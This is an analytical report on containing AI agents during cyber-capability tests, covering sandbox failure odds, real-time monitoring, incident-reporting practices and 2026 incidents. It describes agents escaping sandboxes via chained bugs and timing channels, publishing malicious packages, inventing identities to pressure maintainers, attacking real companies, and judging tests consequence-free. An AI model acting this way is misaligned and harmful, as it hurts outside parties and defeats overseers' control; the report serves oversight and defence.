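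The assumption that runs are independent matters a good deal here, because a misconfiguration affects every run in the same environment. Suppose that one environment in 20 is misconfigured, that agents breach it in 2 percent of runs, and that the other environments are safe. The average is still 0.1 percent per run, but a series of 1,000 runs in one environment now has only about a 5 percent chance of any breach. If that environment is misconfigured, the tester should expect about 20 breaches. A clean record in one environment therefore gives little assurance about the next, so testers have good reason to check each one before use.

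### Layers of defence that fail together

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It said it had also needed explicit boundaries in the prompt, a process for verifying that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run.

If two isolation layers each fail once in 100 runs, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same run once in 10,000. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one double failure is about 10 percent, whereas either layer alone would almost certainly fail at least once.

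However, the benefit of a second layer depends heavily on the two layers failing independently. Suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance of a double failure in one run is then 0.1 × 0.01 for the shared cause, plus 0.009 × 0.009 for coincidence, or about 1 in 925. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one double failure rises to about 66 percent, and most of the second layer's benefit is lost.

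The prompts in the Irregular tests are an example of a dependent layer. They could have given some protection if the network was open, but they stated that there was no internet access, which was true only while the configuration held. When the configuration failed, that statement became false and gave the agents a reason to carry on. An instruction not to use the internet doesn't depend on the configuration, although it still relies on the model to obey.

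Adding one layer can weaken another. OpenAI's logging and metrics connections helped it oversee its models, but they were also among the services in which its agents found flaws. And if the same engineer configures the network and writes the check, one misunderstanding may affect both. Irregular has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. The American agencies recommend outside auditors, who seem less likely to share a company's mistaken beliefs.

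The calculation also underestimates the risk from capable agents, because it treats failures as accidents. An agent trying to escape can search for faults and combine them. In OpenAI's tests, some models escaped their sandboxes by exploiting a series of bugs, and others communicated between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. The American agencies advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

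### Evidence that an environment is sealed

No test can rule out every hole, and trial runs alone cannot get close to the low probabilities that a large series needs. A tester has to combine several kinds of evidence:

- A dated record of the configuration in force, with every permitted connection and the reason for it.
- Failed attempts to reach outside addresses from every machine, including the targets and supporting services. The network log should show these attempts, because an empty log may only mean that nothing was recording.
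- A planted fault that the checks managed to find. If they miss a hole that the tester made deliberately, they may miss accidental ones as well.
- Failed escape attempts by a model at least as capable as the one under test, with the computing budget stated. OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens in its exercise, so a probe with a tiny fraction of that budget is weak evidence.
- Traffic records from outside the sandbox showing that nothing except the permitted connection was in use during the run.
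- A repeat of the checks after any change or stoppage. Before anyone restarts agents after an incident, the American agencies want operators to validate the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms.

Such checks can find faults in a test environment even when no accident has occurred. In August, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

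Expert review of a design is useful but does not replace checks on the finished system. AISI built a cyber range called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review its security architecture. The range still had a misconfigured router, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fault let models make their connections appear to come from inside the simulated network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The fault was in the range's internal defences, and there is no sign that it let a model reach the real internet, but a similar mistake at the outer boundary could have.

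Evidence about isolation also goes out of date as models improve. In August 2025, AISI wrote that more capable models and higher-stakes evaluations would need more secure sandboxes, although its main concern then was agents accidentally damaging infrastructure. Models have improved quickly since then. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with some help from the router fault. The newer models tested hypotheses about the network's defences and built their own tools, and an agent could use the same skills against a sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to escape a sandbox would therefore be weak evidence that the sandbox could contain either newer model.

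## Monitoring runs, stopping them and reporting incidents

Even a carefully checked test environment may have an undiscovered hole, so testers also need to watch each run and be able to end it. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some of its high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the runs had finished.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random sample of 1 percent of the transcripts in Anthropic's July search would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six runs with intrusions, and a 10 percent sample would have had about a 47 percent chance. Reviewing transcripts after a run is also too late to stop an intrusion. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said after the incidents that AI needs real-time oversight and that detection after the fact would not be enough.

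Reviewing a run afterwards is still useful, because reviewers can look for problems that nobody anticipated during it. Anthropic found all four of its incidents this way, and has since extended these reviews to most of the other work its staff do with frontier agents.

### What a real-time monitor does

In its August practices, Anthropic asks outside testers to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor can be another AI model or a set of fixed rules.

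The model's reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, as Mythos 5's did before it published its malicious package. But reasoning is unreliable evidence on its own, since Mythos 5 mostly explained away or ignored the signs that the internet was real. Network records show what left the machine, regardless of what the agent wrote. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so network records may become more important.

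The monitor also needs the same list of targets, permitted actions and network boundaries as the agent, because in a cyber test the same commands can be part of the assigned task on one server and a crime on another. At AISI in July, the prompt had no rules for using the internet, so a monitor working from that prompt would have had little basis for stopping an agent that invented identities.

Under Anthropic's practices, the monitor should end the run and alert a person whenever the agent breaches the scope. Anthropic built a narrower classifier for its own evaluations, which checks whether a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly obtains internet access. When the classifier detects one of these behaviors, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

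Blocking actions in advance matters because some, such as publishing malicious software, are hard to undo. The classifier seems well suited to the fault at Irregular, where the internet connection was unexpected. It would have been less useful at AISI, where the connection was intentional and only a monitor given the scope could have detected the misuse.

Both of Anthropic's arrangements sensibly allow a run to end without waiting for a person's decision. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that AISI had caught and stopped its agents quickly. AISI stopped them within an hour of discovery, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. AISI has since introduced real-time monitoring,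 one of three changes it had promised to make before resuming its highest-risk tests.

The person who receives the alert has to establish whether it is genuine, whether other runs are affected, and who outside the test needs a warning.

### False alarms and missed events

If 10 runs in a series of 10,000 breach scope, a monitor might catch nine of them and wrongly flag 1 percent of the other runs. Staff would then receive about 109 alarms, of which about 100 would be false. A monitor that checks every action separately needs to be much more accurate, because even if it wrongly flags only one action in 10,000, a run of 500 actions has about a 5 percent chance of being stopped by mistake.

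Each false alarm wastes computing time and interrupts someone's work. If there are too many, people may also stop taking alarms seriously. Anthropic had a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives. As a result, some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

A missed event can do much more harm than a false alarm, but much of that harm falls on people outside the test. The tester bears the burden of false alarms, so it has an incentive to make the monitor too lenient.

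This choice is harder in cyber tests because agents often misbehave without affecting anyone outside. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Ending every run in which an agent took a shortcut could discard a lot of good data. A better rule would be to record shortcuts taken inside the simulation for later review and to end the run at any unauthorised contact with an outside system.

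### The American agencies' ten practices

On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. National Law Review sets them out in five stages. The agencies drew on NIST's existing guidance for cyber incidents and on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

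The document introduces the term "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) for an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become an SI control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, an SI control incident is caused by the AI system itself.

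An agent that contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation can therefore cause a control incident without hacking anything. The definition also covers agents that exploit a weakness caused by human error, such as the open connections at Irregular. The Opus 4.7 case is less clear because a real company had the same name as the fictional target. An operator could argue that the attack was "instructed", although the instructions surely implied that the agent should attack only the fictional one.

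**Preparation (practices 1 and 2).** The first practice covers technical controls. Besides restricting network access, operators should give agents only the information and tools they need and, where possible, discard infrastructure after one use. They should also block ways for an agent to persist after a shutdown, such as code that relaunches itself. The second practice covers staff and organisation. It includes drills, severity scores, a channel for outsiders to report problems, and a risk assessment before work starts. One assessment can cover several runs, but operators would need to renew it for each new model to avoid repeating AISI's mistake of relying on an old judgement about internet access.

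**Detection (practices 3 and 4).** Operators should define each agent's boundaries and monitor the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network. They should also place "canaries", decoys such as a false password on an off-limits server, to reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not. Canaries will probably cause few false alarms, because an agent doing its assigned task has no reason to touch them. The fourth practice is to protect the monitors. Agents must not be able to alter the logs, and operators should treat a model's output as a possible attack on whatever reads it, because an agent could write text that misleads a monitor that is itself an AI model.

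**Response (practices 5 and 6).** Operators should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke the credentials the agents accessed. According to The Vanguard USA, they should also have shutdown policies in case a monitor fails or is tampered with. They should keep the model weights, environments and logs needed for an investigation, including records of actions that the controls rejected. These records matter because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains.

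The agencies also want people to verify the key facts and want models from a different family to cross-check them. This would have helped Anthropic's large transcript search, because it relied on a Claude model to review the flagged transcripts.

**Recovery (practice 7).** Operators should confirm that containment works before they restart any agents.

**Reporting (practices 8 to 10).** Operators should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, even if those systems were only a route to another target. They should share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' security staff, and pass on lessons to developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers. After meeting any legal duties, they should voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near-misses, and explain the agent's actions as well as the damage. Finally, they should inform the public,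 where appropriate, as early as feasible.

### What the practices leave out

The definition excludes actions that result from a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It also excludes models that someone has deliberately backdoored. The agencies treat both as instructed behaviour because the agent was following somebody's orders.

This has some logic, since existing security guidance already covers attackers and the new problem is an agent that exceeds its task without one. But an operator may need days to find out whether an attacker was involved, so it is safer to treat every such event as a control incident until the evidence shows otherwise.

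The chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga raises a broader objection in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He argues that the practices address AI developers and testers, whereas many of those affected had nothing to do with the tests. He says four companies disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, and that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. He estimates the total at more than 80, but outsiders cannot easily check his count.

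His complaint that the document does not cover victims is too strong, because the eighth practice requires operators to notify and help them. But he is right that the document gives victims little advice on what to do next. For example, the agencies tell an operator to cancel only the credentials it controls, so the victim has to find and cancel the rest. The monitoring practice also omits the systems that issue and check identities and access tokens. Their logs, which the agent did not write, can show what it did inside the victim's network.

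Outside companies can prepare for some of this. A checklist from SANS, a cyber security training organisation, includes whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test. The plan should set out whom to call, what to request and what obligations the company has to its own customers. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project, like the one Mythos 5 tried to deceive, will find such planning harder and depends much more on a quick, clear warning from the tester.

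### Who to tell, and how soon

The affected party should be told first, preferably within hours, so that it can fix the vulnerability, cancel stolen credentials and save its logs before they expire. An executive at Mitiga notes in TechRadar that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. By his count, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, which would have left six days to save the earliest records. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, by which time many of the logs could have expired.

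The developer needs to know almost as quickly, because the same model may be running in other tests. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI. It may have needed some of that time to identify the model's actions, but it could have sent a preliminary warning before finishing its analysis.

The evaluator should next warn any other clients that used the same environment. Irregular gave OpenAI such a warning in July, but these warnings can fall outside formal reporting systems. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, which helps organisations learn from each other, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. A law that requires only the formal notice would not oblige an evaluator to warn its clients. Contracts could require it to do so. ExecutiveGov reported that participants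 in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

Authorities may set their own reporting deadlines, such as the EU Code's 2 to 15 days. A US Senate bill would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

Public disclosure can usually wait until the affected party has had a chance to secure its systems. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that customer safety may require contacting users before going public (*What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*). But one unresponsive victim should not delay publication indefinitely. Anthropic published its July account before it had reached every affected organisation, and it did not name the organisations.

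### How long disclosure takes

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI, compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. In each, an agent took a harmful action its operator had not intended. IT Brew reported that the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. About 14 of the disclosures (24 percent) fully explained the root cause, and 12 percent identified the exact model and version.

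Manifold has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these problems. Its ledger covers agents in general, not only agents in tests, and leaves out incidents that companies have not disclosed. Some of those may eventually be disclosed after much longer delays, so 70 days could be an underestimate. Manifold also found that 92 percent of "core details" about the agents' setup were not entirely public, but that figure includes details that were partly disclosed.

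The 70 days also include both the time taken to notice an incident and to publish it. For the incidents in tests, most of the known delay came before anyone noticed them.

| Case | First action to discovery | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Up to about three months | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | About seven months | One to six weeks |
| AISI's cyber range | Up to 3 days | 7 days |
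| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Unknown | 6 days after Irregular's notice |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | At least 4 days | 1 day |

These companies may have published unusually quickly because the incidents were already attracting attention. Hugging Face, for example, had disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI traced it. Even so, judging by the figures, a publication deadline would have saved days, while better monitoring could have saved months. In a later case that fits this pattern, a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar.

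Investigators who publish quickly may also do so before they know the cause. Anthropic published its July account within a week of the discovery but later withdrew some of its conclusions about the models' beliefs. A short early notice followed by a fuller report would let others protect themselves without forcing investigators to guess.

### Deciding to resume

The American agencies advise organisations to start or resume work only when senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The seventh practice lists the evidence leaders should have. Staff should rebuild the system from verified copies, fix or report the flaws the agent used, and check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. The organisation should then record its decision and the remaining risk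 it accepts.

Replaying the incident is a useful minimum because it tests the repairs against a real event. But it could encourage testers to block one route and miss a slightly different one, so they should also try variations.

National Law Review adds that recovery from an incident during training must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it might learn to avoid the monitor. For this reason, Anthropic modified its classifier for training environments.

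Anthropic and AISI both restarted their tests before the agencies published these practices.

| | Anthropic's outside cyber tests | AISI's highest-risk cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Start of pause | 23 July | After the alert on 28 July |
| Restart | By 31 August | Most evaluation activity by 1 October |
| Length | At most 39 days | About nine weeks |
| Main changes | Isolation checks, solvable tasks, clear limits in prompts and real-time monitoring | Tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a review of test design |
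| Outside help | METR review planned | Support from the NCSC |
| Analysis of the model's behaviour | Still under way at the restart | Published on 23 October |

Neither AISI nor Anthropic waited for a full explanation of why its agents had misbehaved. This is defensible if containment works regardless of how the model behaves, but it makes the evidence for containment more important. AISI could obtain that evidence more easily because it runs its own test environments. Anthropic's outside tests run on its partners' systems. According to its August post, Anthropic asked those partners to commit to the new practices, but a commitment is weaker evidence than the results of a check.

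A restart can also be partial. When Anthropic resumed most of its training in August, it kept some high-risk environments paused until people could review them or an updated classifier was ready. Resuming the least dangerous work first lets staff look for faults in the new controls while less is at stake.

Anthropic's post does not name the person who approved the restart. For an outside test, it would probably be best for one person from the developer and one from the evaluator to sign off on a restart. Neither should be responsible for the model's release date, and both should see the results of the checks.

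### A hypothetical incident

Suppose an independent evaluator is testing an unreleased model, whose developer has signed the EU Code, in a supposedly offline cyber range. One of the target machines has an internet connection that nobody knows about, and the agent uses it to log in to a real company's server with a password it has found. The times below show what a well-prepared evaluator and developer might achieve.

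| Time | Step | Deadline in current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 02:10 | The monitor ends the run and alerts the person on call | Immediate under Anthropic's practices |
| 02:25 | The evaluator pauses all similar runs and saves the logs | No fixed deadline |
| 03:30 | The evaluator warns the company and identifies the password | No fixed deadline |
| 04:00 | The evaluator tells the developer | None, unless their contract sets one |
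| Day 1 | The evaluator warns other clients that used the same environment | None, unless their contracts set one |
| By day 5 | The developer sends its first report to the EU's AI Office, if this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
| Day 6 | The developer and evaluator report voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA | No fixed deadline |
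| Day 10 | They publish a short account | "As early as feasible" |
| Day 35 | Both sign the decision to resume, after replaying the incident | None, because the decision should depend on the evidence |
| Later | The developer sends its final report and root cause to the AI Office | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |

The evaluator knows about the incident first, but the only fixed reporting deadlines here apply to the developer. If the evaluator waited until day 20 to tell the developer, the developer could send its first report as late as day 25 and still meet the Code's deadline. A contract that required the evaluator to warn both the affected company and the developer within a few hours would remove most of that delay.

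## What containment does to the accuracy of test results

Containment protects outsiders during a test, but it can make the result less accurate. A real attacker can read last week's security notices, download a new tool, rent a server and keep trying for months. An agent in a sealed sandbox has only what the testers put there, and it has to stop when its budget runs out. If it fails at the task, the developer may release the model with light protections, and attackers may then discover that it does much better with an internet connection, which would put far more people at risk than the containment protected.

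AISI opened the internet connection in its July test for this reason. The argument is good, but it applies mainly to tests that a model fails.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on its capabilities. Sealing the environment doesn't weaken this evidence, because the model succeeded without outside help. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have lacked a tool, a large enough budget, a good prompt or some luck.

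AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, shows how much a sealed test can reveal. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran every evaluation with the internet off. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The agents had no login details or hints, and had to recover an administrator account's password hash, an encoded form of the password that an attacker can reuse to log in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished.

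AISI described these results as the models' minimum capabilities. But the same test is weak evidence that the older GPT-5.6 Sol lacks these capabilities. It failed every time, but it might have succeeded if it could have looked up recent attack research.

A success proves an ability only under the conditions of the test. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and its software lacked the latest patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, who said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

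The technology used to simulate a network can make the target easier to attack. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they worked poorly with nested virtualisation, in which one simulated computer runs inside another (Help Net Security). The agents were looking for credentials, so this may have made some of their steps easier than on a real network.

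An open test can also overstate ability, because an agent may find a published answer. OpenAI faced a related problem with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training (contamination). It therefore built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unknown vulnerabilities. A sealed environment makes this kind of test more accurate, because an agent with a live connection could look up reports on the recent flaws, which would put its score in doubt again.

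A sealed test is therefore a sound basis for restricting a model but a poor one for deciding that it needs no restrictions. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its highest level of cyber risk, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI's findings support that rating, so internet access during the test could hardly have changed the conclusion. Internet access could matter a great deal when testing a model that nearly solves the range and is then released to the public.

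### What can replace the open internet

Time is the easiest of the attacker's advantages to supply, because a longer run costs money but doesn't need an internet connection. The right substitute for each of the others depends on what the agent would have used the internet for.

If an agent needs tools, testers can store them in the sandbox beforehand. In Zero Energy, the agents started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard attack software. Stored tools can include much of what a competent attacker would download, but testers may leave out a tool the agent needs and then mistake its absence for a lack of ability. To reduce this risk, testers can record failed downloads, add whatever the agent tried to fetch, and repeat the run. The problem may also shrink as models improve, since both Astra models built or repaired their own tools during the test.

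Testers can also install local copies of real software, so that the agent attacks the same code it would encounter outside containment. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses real software and hardware without planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of them in widely used products, but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved.

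A local copy preserves the original's flaws but leaves out anything that runs on another company's servers. Zero Energy, for example, had no cloud service to check users' identities, and AISI acknowledged that a network kept entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. Copies also go out of date, which can distort results in either direction. Old software is easier to attack, but an agent with only old security notices will not know the newest methods.

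Simulated websites and people are necessary when an attack depends on deceiving someone, because it would be irresponsible to test an agent on strangers. Testers can still observe the agent's choices, such as whether it invents an identity and what it does after a refusal. Simulations are much less reliable for measuring whether the deception would work, since a simulated person may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. They can also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Anthropic says that the human messages in its simulations, which are written by a language model, may read that way.

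An allowlist gives the agent access to current information from the listed services. However, the agent can't freely choose where to look, and repeated refusals from the gateway may be a clue that it is being tested. An allowlist also leaves some risk to outsiders, so it makes most sense when a stored copy would be out of date within days.

AISI has moved towards these substitutes since July. In August, it promised to limit in advance how far a misbehaving agent could get. By December, it was running Zero Energy offline with stored tools and separately monitoring the agents' actions to keep them within the test.

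The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the simulated network and one inside. This should improve accuracy as well as safety. In the first version, the router fault put agents further inside the network than AISI had intended, so their success was better evidence of what they could do after an intrusion than of whether they could break in.

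Evaluators could best measure what a sealed test misses by running the same models on the same range with and without internet access. AISI could do this without putting anyone at risk by repeating offline the tests it has already run on older models with an open connection. The results would give evaluators some idea of how much to adjust a sealed score, although the adjustment might differ for newer models.

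### AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

Simulations matter most in tests of a model's tendencies, because the behaviour being tested could harm outsiders. On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out the kind of attack that Mythos 5 had attempted in July. AISI ran the test before the model's public release, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off and no access to the real internet.

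Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a typical attack. The model started with a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. It then proposed attacking targets outside the scope of the test, chose a piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. To get the code accepted, it created false identities, made harmless contributions to gain trust, and posted supportive comments under other names. The simulated reviewer approved the code.

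Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI changed the prompt to limit the scope to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

Help Net Security reports the percentages but not the number of runs. The smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, though larger or unequal samples would also fit. With 48 runs each, the 95 percent intervals would be about 17 to 44 percent for Astra and 1 to 17 percent for Sol. The difference between the models would then be unlikely to be due to chance, but each rate would be quite uncertain.

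There are also good reasons not to treat 29.2 percent as the rate at which Astra would attack real projects:

- The model started from a summary of failures, and agents seem more likely to leave their scope when the intended route has failed. The rate on ordinary tasks could be much lower.
- A completed attack depends partly on the simulated reviewer. In July, a real maintainer refused the code that Mythos 5 submitted. The share of runs in which the model *attempted* an attack would be a cleaner measure of its tendency.
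- Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might simply have refused.
- The model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI considers this the main limitation.

OpenAI reported the opposite ranking from its own tests, with Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI figures in which Sol exceeded its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

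Both sets of results could be correct, because a model that behaves well in one kind of situation can behave badly in another. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's result of zero would have been seriously misled about how the model behaved in AISI's scenario. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI clarified in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

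AISI's test suggests that evaluators can study a dangerous tendency without exposing anyone to harm, at least once they know what to look for. In a simulation, they can show that a model will sometimes deceive a reviewer when it has the chance. They can also compare models under identical conditions, which is difficult on the live internet. They cannot reliably estimate how often a model would behave this way outside the simulation, and AISI concluded only that it was "possible" that Astra would attempt the behaviour there.

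The method also depends on information from earlier incidents, which AISI found helpful in designing the test. AISI believes it can scale up this approach substantially, but said that finding failures no earlier model had shown is an urgent and open problem.

### What a model does when nobody has set limits

Anthropic and the American agencies both want testers to set clear limits for an agent. Explicit limits make a test safer, but the test then measures whether the agent obeys them rather than whether it can judge for itself what to avoid. Evaluators have reason to care about that judgement as well, because users often forget to tell an agent what it must not do.

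Anthropic's September assessment of its incidents contains some of the best evidence on how much the instructions matter. Its researchers used a method called resampling, in which they cut off the transcript of a real run just before a harmful action, changed some of the text, and had the model continue from there many times. They then used another model to check whether each continuation still included the action.

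The researchers replayed Opus 4.7's transcript from the point where it found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. With the transcript unchanged, the model acted against the company's site in about 69 percent of replays. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old made almost no difference, because the model was already treating the company as real. A banner on the site prohibiting access cut the rate to about 23 percent, and most of those replays involved only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

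If the original test had included that note, Anthropic would probably have recorded perfect behaviour. It would not have learned that the model would attack a company it had identified as real unless told not to.

The effect of an instruction on Mythos 5 also depended on when the model received it. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action.

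| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the momentum of the model's recent activity can override an instruction. Limits stated only at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore work less well than they would in a short test. A test that repeats the limits at every step may make a model look more obedient than it would be in ordinary use.

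Letting a model end a task can also hide its tendencies. When the researchers told Anthropic's internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. This option is a good safety measure, but a test that includes it cannot show what the model does without it.

Resampling avoids some of the problems of a full simulation because most of the text comes from a real incident. It also puts nobody at risk, since a model can imitate the replies from outside systems. But it works only for situations that have already occurred, and some of the bad behaviour may continue what was already in the transcript. The edited passages may also be unrealistic.

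A developer might object that a model cannot break a rule that nobody gave it. The objection is fair when the scope is ambiguous. For example, an agent that attacks an unlisted machine inside a cyber range may only be confused. The objection is much less convincing when an agent invents several people to pressure a volunteer, because no reasonable reading of a hacking exercise includes that.

Evaluators can get both kinds of evidence by running a task in a sealed simulation, first without explicit limits and then with them, as AISI did with Astra, and publishing the two rates separately. Any test with an outside connection should include the limits. This gives the tester less information about the model's judgement, but exposing uninvolved people to an unrestricted agent is not an acceptable way to get it.

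### When the model suspects a test

The 2026 evidence suggests that a model that recognises a test may behave worse than normal, because it concludes that its actions will have no consequences. This adds to researchers' usual worry that such a model will behave better than normal.

In the same assessment, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. This figure did not come from resampling. The researchers built a capture-the-flag exercise with no solution inside its scope and placed it in a simulated version of the internet. They counted runs in which the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent of runs. (Anthropic's October figure of 83 percent is a separate result, from replays of the attack at AISI.)

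With 150 runs, the 95 percent interval for Mythos 5 is fairly narrow, at about 75 to 88 percent. That interval accounts only for chance, and the larger uncertainty is how well the test represents ordinary use. An automated auditor controlled the simulated world and tried to bring out bad behaviour, so Anthropic expects the rates to be higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic also does not know how often agents in ordinary use meet an impossible task with unclear limits.

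Evaluation awareness makes the figure even harder to interpret. In 76 percent of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. It did not state in any harmful run that both were real. The model's conclusion was correct, since the environment was a simulation.

The test result shouldn't be dismissed as a willingness to misbehave only in a game, because Mythos 5 also called its surroundings simulated while it was publishing malicious software on the real internet. A model's belief that it is in a simulation excuses its behaviour only if the belief is reliable, and in this case it wasn't. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this belief because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

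A more realistic simulation may not solve the problem. Anthropic's internal research model concluded that the real internet was a replica, partly because some replies arrived implausibly fast and a well-known public storage site was missing. A model that can mistake the real internet for a replica could also conclude that it is in a test, however realistic the simulation is.

A better approach may be to vary the signs of realism and measure whether the behaviour changes. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its attack, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it continued towards the attack stayed at around 45 percent. This suggests that believing it was in a simulation was not the main reason for its behaviour. Only an unambiguous statement that the server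 was live made it abandon its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

The model also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see (27 percent of answers, compared with 13 percent otherwise). The difference is not large, but it is a reason to trust the model's actions more than its interview answers.

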